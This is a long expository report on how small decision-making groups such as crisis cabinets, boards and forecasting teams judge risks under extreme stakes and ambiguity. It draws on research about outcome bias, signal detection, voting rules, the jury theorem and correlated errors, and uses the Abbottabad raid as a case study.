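# How well very small groups decide when the stakes are extreme and the facts uncertain

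## What makes a decision good when it can be made only once?

Boards, committees and crisis cabinets make many of the decisions that could end in catastrophe. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have long studied how well such small groups decide. A small group here means about three to fifteen people who talk to one another and reach one decision. The question now also applies to the boards and trusts that oversee companies building advanced AI. The hardest decisions have extreme stakes, meaning that the possible loss is very large and irreversible, so the group cannot learn by trying again. Often the evidence is also so thin that informed people disagree about how likely the loss is.

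The American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 shows much of the difficulty on a smaller scale. That spring, intelligence officers suspected that the Al Qaeda leader was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the question went through roughly 40 intelligence reviews. In March President Obama asked several advisers to explain the uncertainty as clearly as they could. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Most people seemed to be at about 80, and some were as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused. He ordered the raid anyway, and American commandos found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

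### Process and outcome

The discovery of bin Laden in the compound favours the officer who said 95 per cent over the doubters, but only mildly. Bin Laden either was there or was not, so each figure expressed an adviser's confidence, given the evidence available. Something that a careful analyst rates at 60 per cent should happen more often than not. Someone who had thought 95 and 40 equally good readings of the evidence should afterwards prefer 95 by odds of 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1. Between 95 and 60 the odds are 1.6 to 1. It would take a run of similar cases to show whose judgement was better, and this was a single case.

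Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same things and that they differed because of their past experience. His own included the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons nine years earlier. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" of analysts instructed to be sceptical, and Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight for that reason.

They also argue that the good outcome does not show that the process was sound. Process quality is how well a group gathered information, compared options and tested its plan, regardless of the outcome. They object that nobody combined the estimates for the president or told him how much they might change if he waited. Waiting was risky, since bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave. Suppose the estimate is 70 per cent. If every source is exhausted, waiting will add almost no information. If analysts have an even chance of settling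 the question within a month, waiting may be worth the risk. The sensible decision may well differ between these situations even though the probability is the same, so a good process has to make clear which one the group is in.

People find it hard to judge a process without looking at the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a man of 55 with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students rated that choice 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it failed, although the physician knew the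 same things in both versions. Outcome bias is letting the result change one's view of a decision when one already knows everything the decider knew.

The sample of twenty students was small, and each of them saw both versions, which let some remember and repeat their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the ratings were 1.71 and 0.96. These participants judged one short medical story with nothing at stake, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a parliamentary inquiry, though its direction is more likely to.

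Outcome bias is closely related to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning a result, that it was more likely than it seemed at the time. Together, they can lead an investigator to believe both that a disaster was foreseeable and that the people who risked it must have reasoned badly, whatever the odds.

An outsider who does not know what the deciders knew may still reasonably take a bad result as a first hint of a bad decision. Results also teach people about probabilities, but, as Baron and Hershey point out, only across a sequence of similar decisions. Organisations that face rare events have very few cases to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a tension in how they learn between agreeing on what an event meant and getting its meaning right. Learning is even harder when the stakes are extreme, because only groups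 that survive their gamble can learn from it, and they may take survival as proof of good judgement.

### Two ways to be wrong

A group deciding whether to go ahead with something dangerous can make two kinds of mistake: going ahead when the danger is real, called a miss, and stopping when it is not, called a false alarm. The terms come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists then applied to human judgement. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 primer on the theory, defines a miss as reporting that no signal is present when one is; here the signal is the danger. In the Abbottabad case the danger was that bin Laden was not there, so a miss would have been raiding a stranger's house in a foreign country, and a false alarm would have been calling off the raid when bin Laden was there.

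Both mistakes happen because dangerous and safe situations can produce the same evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor has to pick a cut-off, and a lower one catches more disease but alarms more healthy people. The same trade-off applies to breast cancer. If radiologists act whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 per cent, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2 per cent might catch 95 and alarm 50. Only better evidence, which makes the two conditions easier to tell apart, reduces both mistakes at once.

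Where to put the cut-off depends on how common the danger is and on what each mistake costs. Swets and colleagues give a formula, which for a choice between stopping and going ahead reads:

threshold = (chance of safety ÷ chance of danger) × (benefit of rightly going ahead + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of rightly stopping + cost of a miss)

The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be under danger than under safety before the group should stop. In an invented example, a false alarm does 10 units of net harm, a miss does 1,000, and the chance of danger before the latest evidence arrives is 0.5 per cent. The odds against danger are then 199 to 1, and the threshold is 199 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or about 2. The group should therefore stop if the new evidence is at least twice as likely under danger as under safety. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would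 be 199, and evidence would almost never be strong enough to justify stopping.

The harm from the two mistakes can easily differ by that much or more. A false alarm often means a delay or a lost profit, and the group can reconsider next month. After a miss with extreme stakes, nobody can reconsider. But a group that calls off a raid may lose its target for good, and in a war crisis holding back may be as dangerous as acting, which leaves no safe choice. The mistakes also differ in what people see afterwards. A miss is usually obvious to everyone, while after a false alarm nobody sees what going ahead would have led to, and those who wanted to go ahead can say for years that there was never any danger.

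### Risk and ambiguity

The formula needs a probability of danger, and a group may have no agreed figure for it. Since Frank Knight in the 1920s, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they do not. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not settle the probabilities, so informed people disagree about them. Knight thought that numerical probabilities did not apply to important decisions made only once.

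The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), illustrated the difference between known and unknown odds with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. A player wins $100 by drawing the right colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whichever colour they need. No set of probabilities can explain that choice. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red is less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to the quality of their information about the likelihood, as well as to the likelihood and the payoff. He expected high ambiguity where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting,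 and also where different people's expectations differ widely. Expectations at the Abbottabad meeting differed widely enough to meet that last condition easily.

Scholars disagree about what a group should do about ambiguity. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the preference for the known urn a fallacy. On their view, a range of probabilities always implies a single figure. If estimates of 40 and 80 per cent seem equally credible, the chance to act on is 60 per cent; if the higher one seems twice as credible, it is 67. With equal weights, the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent that Obama heard average 69. They say that a decider should account for caution when valuing the possible results, and that adjusting the probability out of caution as well confuses two separate questions.

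Ellsberg thought a reasonable person could decline to rely on the best estimate alone and give some weight to what would happen if it were badly wrong. His rule scores each option by combining its expected result under the best estimate with its worst expected result under any estimate that still seems reasonable. The less confidence a person has in the best estimate, the more the worst result counts.

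In the invented example, the decision can depend on how much weight the worst estimate gets. Suppose the group's best estimate of the danger is still half of one per cent, but its members think anything from 0.1 to 5 per cent is reasonable. Compared with stopping, going ahead is worth about +5 units on the best estimate and about −40 on the worst. Someone who puts nine-tenths of the weight on the best estimate gets a score just above zero and goes ahead. At eight-tenths the score is about −4, and the same person stops. Averaging can also lead the group to stop, because the midpoint between 0.1 and 5 per cent is 2.55, well above the roughly 1 per cent at which going ahead stops being worthwhile. When one mistake is a hundred times worse than the other, a single high estimate that the group finds credible can decide the matter under either approach. The practical disagreement is then over who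 is credible, which the group has to judge because the arithmetic can't settle it.

### A small group, a crowd and one person

In a crowd, as statisticians use the word, people answer separately, and averaging their answers cancels many of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated. Members of a small group can also talk, which lets them combine their evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of large unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. Their average is 35 per cent, but if each had known what the other knew, both would presumably have gone above 40. If the two discoveries are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) puts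 the chance at about 84 per cent.

Discussion also lets members distort one another's judgement. A person who expects the group to average its estimates has a reason to exaggerate, and Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the 95 per cent figure may have been exaggerated for this reason. Members differ in rank, and a junior member may owe a job to the leader. In many crisis cabinets the leader makes the final decision, as Obama did, while a board normally votes. Members may also share loyalties because the same leader picked them all or because they trained at the same institution. Such people tend to make correlated errors, so the size of the group gives a false impression of safety.

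A person deciding alone has nobody else in the room who might know a missing fact or have a reason to object. A group may have such people, but it needs some way to turn several opinions into one decision, and each member can feel less responsible for the result.

### Four kinds of evidence

Laboratory tasks give the cleanest comparisons because researchers can assign people to groups at random and change one feature, such as whether members talk before they vote. Their main weakness is that little is at stake. Participants are often strangers who will be paid the same whatever they decide and will never meet again. Many tasks also have a known right answer, which the hardest real decisions lack.

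In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for real political or economic events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Over enough questions, this can separate good judges from lucky ones, which a single case like the Abbottabad raid could not do. But it works only for questions that come up often and resolve soon, and questions about catastrophes do neither. Tournaments also score only what people believe, not whether they would have acted on it.

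Studies of coded historical cases involve real stakes. Researchers read accounts of many crises, rate each group's process against a checklist, rate the outcome, and look for a link between the two. But the raters usually know how the crisis ended, as did the historians they rely on. In the heart operation experiment, the word "failed" alone lowered the rating of the same decision by more than a point. A similar effect among raters could create an apparent link between bad process and bad results where none existed.

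Recordings and official inquiries give the most detail about what particular people said and did, but they cover an unrepresentative set of decisions. Few leaders have recorded their meetings, and governments rarely set up a commission to examine a decision that went well, as Baron and Hershey remark. An inquiry may find that a group ignored a warning, but without a matching study of successes, nobody knows how often successful groups did the same.

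Without a public recording, accounts can differ even on basic facts. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Obama concluded the odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad were about 50/50. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, in a clip broadcast by WUSF (2014). *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes the 50/50 reading and says Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

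## Do small groups judge better than individuals?

A member who has the right answer may convince the others, but discussion can also strengthen a mistake that most members already share. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed experiments that compared groups with people working alone, and found no clear pattern. But *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) summarises that review as finding that groups were more biased than individuals in most of the experiments. An average over so many different tasks would be of little use to a particular board or cabinet, so Kerr and colleagues also worked out what makes a group better or worse than its members.

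By bias they mean error that leans in a consistent direction, away from what logic, probability theory or an agreed rule would recommend. They leave out random errors, which scatter in all directions. They write b for the size of a bias among individuals and B for its size among groups, and define:

relative bias = B − b

A positive figure means that groups are more biased than people deciding alone.

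### From five opinions to one choice

Relative bias depends above all on how a group turns its members' opinions into one answer. To describe that step, Kerr and colleagues use a model that the psychologist J. H. Davis published in 1973. A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group choice for every split of opinion among the members. The group's overall behaviour then follows from two things, how often each split occurs and what the group does when it occurs:

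chance that the group picks an option = sum, over all splits, of (chance of the split × chance that a group split that way picks the option)

In an invented example, five people choose between a biased option and a sound one. Alone, each would pick the biased option with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The table compares two cases. In the first, the majority always gets its way. In the second, a single member who favors the sound option can always convince the rest.

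| Members who start with the biased option | Chance of this split | Majority decides | One sound member convinces the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | sound | sound |
| 1 | 7.7% | sound | sound |
| 2 | 23.0% | sound | sound |
| 3 | 34.6% | biased | sound |
| 4 | 25.9% | biased | sound |
| 5 | 7.8% | biased | biased |
| **Chance of a biased choice** | | **68%** | **8%** |

Suppose that an unbiased person would never pick the biased option, and that each member of a group of five picks it with probability 0.6. Under majority rule, the group picks it 68 per cent of the time, a relative bias of +8 points. If the probability is 0.4, the group picks it 32 per cent of the time, and relative bias is −8 points. Majority rule pushes the group further in the direction most members lean. With the probability back at 0.6, if one sound member can convince everybody, the group picks the biased option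 only when all five start out wrong. This happens 8 per cent of the time, so relative bias is −52 points. If the sound member needs an ally to convince the others, the group picks the biased option 34 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on the members forming their opinions independently. If all five had read the same faulty briefing and therefore always agreed, the group would pick the biased option 60 per cent of the time under either scheme, because no member could correct the others.

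The kind of bias matters too. Kerr and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people choose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average result. Unbiased people should split evenly, so 40 per cent choosing the gamble is as much a bias as 60 per cent. Majority rule increases the bias in both cases, from 10 points away from an even split to 18, because 40 per cent falls to 32 and 60 per cent rises to 68.

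Another bias is giving weight to something that should not count, such as a defendant's looks. Suppose that, on the same evidence, 60 per cent of people would convict an unattractive defendant and 40 per cent an attractive one. Five-person panels that follow the majority would convict 68 and 32 per cent, so the gap grows from 20 points to 36. With stronger evidence, individuals might convict 90 and 80 per cent. The panels would then convict 99 and 94 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Majority voting therefore reduces an irrelevant influence when the evidence is strong but magnifies it when the case is close, as decisions under ambiguity often are.

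Magnification can also help. People often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is before any particular evidence is considered. If learning that a danger is common rather than rare raises the share of individuals who would stop only from 45 to 55 per cent, the share of majority panels that would stop rises from 41 to 59 per cent, so the panels make more use of the base rate than their members do. Kerr and colleagues conclude that there can be no simple answer to whether individuals or groups are more biased.

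### Where a good argument wins

A single member who reasons correctly can convince the others only if they will recognise the right answer when they hear it. The Wason card task, a puzzle psychologists have used since the 1960s, has such an answer. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people pick the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule and nothing behind the even number could.

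Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online groups of two to five people who answered the puzzle alone, discussed it by text and then answered again. Participants scored a quarter of a point for each card they handled correctly, so the popular wrong answer earned 0.5. The average score rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.72 after it, and 64 per cent of the groups improved. Some groups also did better than the table's most favourable scheme would allow. In 44 per cent of the groups where at least one member finished with the right answer, nobody had it at the start, and the members worked it out together.

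Groups whose members began with more varied answers gained more, whether or not one of those answers was correct. Once the researchers accounted for the number of different starting answers, group size did not help predict the gain. They did not assign people to varied or uniform groups, and part of the link may exist only because a group that starts out unanimous and right has no room to improve. But that can't explain why more varied groups also gained more when nobody started with the right answer.

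A group benefits from a provable answer only if a member finds the proof. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) gave people evidence that becomes suspicious when too much of it points the same way. A product with only glowing reviews, for example, may have a seller who bought them. Individuals did poorly, and collective decisions differed only slightly in accuracy. There was a correct way to reason about the evidence, but if few members found it, discussion would have had little sound reasoning to spread. A crisis cabinet could make the same mistake if ten reassuring reports all came from one informant.

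### Forecasting teams

The most encouraging results for groups come from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the American intelligence community, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister by a given date. One of them, later known as the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry.

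The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible result and the outcome, counted as 1 if that result happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and always saying 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. Horowitz and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance that Afghanistan will sign a security agreement with the United States. If it does sign, "yes" was 0.4 too low and "no" 0.4 too high, so the score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A forecast of 85 per cent would have scored 0.045. Someone who moved from 60 to 85 per cent halfway through the time the question was open would get the average of the two, about 0.18, so people who see the answer early get better scores.

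Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to work alone or in teams that talked on a website. Some of them also took a short course, of about 45 minutes, in reasoning about probability. At the end of the first year the researchers put the best 60 forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. The second year's average Brier scores, for questions open at least a month, were as follows:

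| Condition in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0.26 by giving the actual result a probability of about 64 per cent, 0.16 by giving it about 72 per cent, and 0.07 by giving it about 81 per cent.

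In the first year the researchers also had some people work alone but see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. These people did better than those who worked alone without seeing it and worse than those in teams, so the teams' advantage came from more than seeing other people's numbers. Team members who commented more also forecast more accurately, but the link was modest, and keen members may both comment more and forecast better.

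Horowitz and colleagues analysed 982 forecasters from the second and third years, when teams had 12 to 15 members. Ordinary teams again did better than people working alone, but by much less than the top teams did. To check whether the top teams did well only because their members were already good, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Forecasters were invited to a top team if they were in the most accurate 2 per cent of their condition and had answered at least 45 questions. Scores near the cut-off were so close that luck largely decided who fell on which side, so the comparison resembles a randomised experiment.

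The invitation improved the next year's accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of forecasters' scores on the same question (standard error 0.035), or about a quarter of the typical spread between forecasters. The estimate includes invited people who declined, so it probably understates the benefit for those who joined.

The comparison rules out the forecaster's own earlier skill as the explanation. Horowitz and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the effect of talking from the effect of having unusually able teammates with more information to share. All members of the top teams had also received training, which only some of the other forecasters had. The estimate shows that very good forecasters get even better when they work with one another, but it applies only to people near the line, who were already among the best of a self-selected pool. The researchers also analysed teams'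 messages and found that the more accurate teams cooperated more and reasoned more explicitly in probabilities.

### Hawkish biases in groups

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, got a less hopeful result from problems closer to those a crisis cabinet faces. They ran three large experiments with groups on tendencies that push people towards conflict: thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), readily assuming that the other side meant the harm it caused (the intentionality bias), and being willing to gamble when the options look like losses.

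Groups were about as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither groups with a hierarchy nor groups of equals reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as uniform ones and were marginally more prone to dissension.

The result for hierarchies is unsurprising given the arithmetic of decision schemes. If one person makes the choice, and that person is as likely as anyone else to hold the biased view, a 60 per cent bias stays at 60 per cent unless the advisers change the leader's mind, which is unlikely if most of them hold the same view. The result for groups of equals is harder to explain, since majority rule would normally change the size of a bias. The change may have been too small to detect. In the base-rate example above, a 10-point gap between two conditions grew to about 19 among majority panels. A difference of that size is hard to detect in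 a group experiment because each group supplies only one answer, whatever its size.

The finding on diversity seems to conflict with the card puzzle, where varied groups gained more. But Karadzhov and colleagues measured variety in the answers that members brought to the discussion, which does not necessarily reflect differences in background. If five people of very different backgrounds each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the biased option, the majority will still pick it 68 per cent of the time. If two of them are replaced by people with only a 20 per cent chance, the figure drops to 38 per cent. Diversity helps a majority when it brings in people who are less prone to the mistake in question, and that may have little to do with the characteristics a recruiter can see. In the card puzzle, a member with an unusual answer could also show that it was right, whereas nobody can show in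 the same way that an adversary's offer was sincere. The separate problem of members holding different facts is covered in a later section on dissent.

Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap in how the two make decisions. This makes it easier to believe that officials share the hawkish biases of the ordinary participants in these experiments. However, those participants had little at stake, which is a common weakness of laboratory evidence.

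Groups may also handle new information differently from individuals. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses in a confrontation. Leaders usually infer resolve from costly signals, which are actions that a bluffer would hesitate to take, such as mobilising an army. Groups began with significantly higher estimates of resolve than individuals did, and then changed them less when new information arrived.

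A higher first estimate is not necessarily worse, and a group that has already pooled a lot of evidence should revise its estimate less when one more piece comes in. But if the first estimate is too high and the group is slow to revise it, the group may disregard a sign that the adversary wants a way out. Depending on the situation, it could then be too cautious or escalate against an opponent who was ready to settle. A small group in a fast-moving crisis may therefore depend heavily on the impression it formed in its first hours.

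### Why the results differ

The forecasting tournament and the bias experiments measured different parts of error. Kerr and colleagues deliberately left out random error and people's ability to learn from feedback, while a Brier score penalises every kind of mistake. Suppose the right estimate of some danger is 30 per cent. Twelve advisers fear the adversary a little too much, which raises each estimate by 10 points, and each also errs by about 20 points in a random direction. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500 for one adviser, but 10² + 20² ÷ 12, or about 133, for the average of all twelve, because the random errors largely cancel. A tournament would record this as a large improvement, but a bias experiment would record none because the average is still 10 points too high.

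Much of a forecaster's error comes from not having read the right news, which a teammate can supply. Mellers and colleagues found that accurate teams had members who gathered and shared information. Teammates are less able to correct a tendency to distrust the other side's proposals, because most of them share it and nobody has a missing fact to contribute. Teamwork can therefore help more on a forecasting question with a checkable answer than on a question about an enemy's motives, and many catastrophic decisions depend on both.

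The forecasting teams also never had to reach a decision. Each member entered a separate forecast, and the organisers scored the team by the average of its members' scores, according to Horowitz and colleagues, or by the median, according to Mellers and colleagues. A member who thought the team was wrong could enter a different number, and everybody would later see who had been right. A cabinet or a board has to settle on one course of action, and a member who loses the argument has to accept it. The tournament teams were therefore not quite small groups as this report uses the term. Their results bear most directly on how to prepare estimates for decision-makers, and Horowitz and colleagues themselves compare the teams to working-level staff rather than to top decision-makers.

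Rank also worked differently in these teams than in a cabinet, where members usually know who can dismiss whom. The teams had no appointed leader and talked online under usernames, and most members chose not to reveal their real names. Members earned standing through a record of accuracy that the whole team could see. Horowitz and colleagues expected this to protect the teams from pressure to conform, although they did not test teams with appointed leaders against teams without them.

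The tournament also gave forecasters feedback. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and over two years a forecaster could learn from dozens of them. By the second year the organisers knew who their best forecasters were, which allowed them to form the top teams. A group facing extreme stakes may meet its kind of decision only once. It can still check how well its members predicted smaller, related events, but that record will not show how well any of them judges a danger that has never occurred.

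## How many members should decide, and by what voting rule?

Before it faces a one-time decision, a group can settle how many people will vote and how many votes are needed to act. Elementary probability shows how these two choices change the chance of a mistake. The effect depends heavily on whether members' mistakes are independent or tend to occur together.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out the best-known result in 1785. He considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and the votes are independent, so learning whether one member was right gives no clue about the others. Among groups with an odd number of members, larger ones are then more likely to be right, and their accuracy approaches 100 per cent as they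 grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The more times the coin is tossed, the more likely it is that most tosses come up right.

If five members are each right with probability p, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

accuracy = 10 × p³(1 − p)² + 5 × p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four members are right. With p = 0.65, the three terms are 0.336, 0.312 and 0.116, so the group is right 76 per cent of the time. A group of nine such members is right 83 per cent of the time, and a group of fifteen is right 89 per cent of the time.

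If members tend to be wrong, the same arithmetic makes the group wrong more often than its members, as the social decision schemes in the previous section showed for biases. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before the group votes. For a group facing a possible catastrophe, that answer is whether the danger is real. The available evidence can be inconclusive, so even a perfect reading of it may give the wrong answer.

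### When members share a mistake

Real groups violate the assumption of independence more often than any other. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. They may all have read the same witness reports, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the time all the members share one judgement, which is right 65 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. Then:

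accuracy = 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × (accuracy of an independent majority)

| Members | Always independent | One shared judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 68% |
| 5 | 76% | 71% |
| 9 | 83% | 74% |
| 15 | 89% | 77% |
| No limit on size | 100% | 82.5% |

When members share a judgement half the time, fifteen of them are about as accurate as five independent members, and five are slightly less accurate than three independent members. In a group of nine with this much overlap, adding six similar members would raise accuracy from 74 to 77 per cent. Reducing the overlap to a quarter of the time would raise it to 78 per cent without adding anyone.

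When members tell one another what they know, their judgements become more alike but also better informed. Harmful overlap in their judgements comes from a shared source that nobody can check, or from a shared habit of thought that nobody notices.

The encyclopedia favours a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups are still more accurate in this version, but even an enormous group's accuracy is limited to the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way. If the evidence misleads most people in one case in ten, no number of voters will raise accuracy above 90 per cent.

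### Why a moderate number can beat a large one

In other models extra members eventually make the group worse. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, had animal groups such as shoals of fish chiefly in mind, but the mathematics applies to any majority vote. Each member relies either on private evidence, which members read independently, or on a cue that everyone sees alike. A very large group becomes reliably right only if:

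(chance that a member relies on private evidence) × (chance that the private evidence is right) > ½

If the product is below a half, a very large group is right exactly as often as the shared cue is, even when most of its members ignore that cue.

Suppose that members rely on private evidence 60 per cent of the time, and that this evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise they follow an official report that they all share, which is right 60 per cent of the time. One person deciding alone is then right in 69 per cent of cases, and a majority vote is right in 73 per cent with three members, 75 with seven, 74 with fifteen and only 66 with 101. When the report is wrong, the only members who vote correctly are those relying on correct private evidence, who make up 45 per cent of the group on average (0.60 × 0.75). A small group sometimes has a majority of such members by chance, but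 a large group rarely does.

Difficult questions, like a misleading report, can make smaller groups more accurate than larger ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematical analysis to calculate average accuracy across easy and hard questions. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, groups of about five to seven randomly chosen experts did better than larger ones when most of the questions were easy and a few were hard. Almost any group gets the easy questions right. Most experts are wrong on the hard ones, and a small sample is more likely to contain a correct majority by luck. Adding members may also stop helping for simpler reasons. *Collective intelligence of random small crowds* (2019) recounts a 1978 study by Hogarth in which groups gained little beyond eight to twelve members.

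Average accuracy over many questions may be the wrong guide for a body that exists mainly to decide one hard question. In the example with the official report, average accuracy varies by only about one percentage point between groups of five and fifteen. But in the dangerous cases, where the report is falsely reassuring, a majority of seven is right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a person deciding alone. If two votes out of seven were enough to stop, the group would stop in 90 per cent of those cases. The voting rule can therefore matter far more than the number of members.

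Adding members can also make a group less accurate when the new members judge less well. If three members are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Adding two members who are each right 55 per cent of the time lowers that to about 85 per cent. The two new members would each have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make the group more accurate.

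### How many votes should stop a dangerous plan?

Majority rule gives votes to stop and votes to go ahead equal weight, although letting a dangerous plan proceed (a miss) may do far more harm than stopping a safe one (a false alarm). A group can allow for this by choosing a halting threshold, the number of votes needed to stop an action. The table assumes five members who vote independently, each voting to stop 70 per cent of the time when a plan is dangerous and 30 per cent of the time when it is safe. It shows the losses over 1,000 plans, 5 per cent of them dangerous, with the harm from one false alarm as the unit. Losses are given for a miss 100 times as harmful as a false alarm and for one 1,000 times as harmful.

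| Votes needed to stop | Dangers caught | Safe plans stopped | Loss if a miss costs 100 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 802 | 912 |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 602 | 1,987 |
| 3 (a majority) | 84% | 16% | 970 | 8,309 |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 2,388 | 23,618 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% | 4,162 | 41,599 |

Of the 1,000 plans, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. If two votes stop a plan, the group misses about 1.5 of the dangerous ones, a loss of 154 units, and wrongly stops 448 of the safe ones, a loss of 448 units. The total of 602 is the lowest in its column. When each miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the lowest total is 912, which comes from letting any one member stop a plan.

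Majority rule is best in this example only while a miss is less than about 44 times as bad as a false alarm. From there to about 240 times, the group should cancel a plan if two members vote to cancel, and from there to about 1,300 times, one vote should be enough. Beyond that, the group should cancel every plan without voting, because even unanimous approval is too unreliable to justify the risk. Voting helps only a little even at 1,000 times, where cancelling all 1,000 plans gives a loss of 950 units, against 912 under the one-vote rule. With stakes like these, five people who are each right 70 per cent of the time would gain more from better evidence than from a better voting rule.

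Groups do worse when their members' errors are correlated. Suppose again that half the time all five share one judgement, as accurate as any single member's. If one vote is enough to stop, the group now catches 85 per cent of dangers instead of 99.8, with 57 per cent false alarms. If two votes are needed, it catches 83 per cent, with 39 per cent false alarms. When all five share a judgement they miss 30 per cent of dangers, so at least 15 per cent get through overall, whatever the threshold. If a miss counts as a loss of 100, two votes are still the best threshold, but the loss rises to 1,194, and the group would do better to cancel everything. Giving each member a veto protects the group only if some member is likely to see the danger when the others don't.

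The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general rule. They consider a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve it. Each member approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the smaller probability p₂. In their model, k approvals are enough when:

(p₁ ÷ p₂)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ (share of bad projects × loss from one) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from one)

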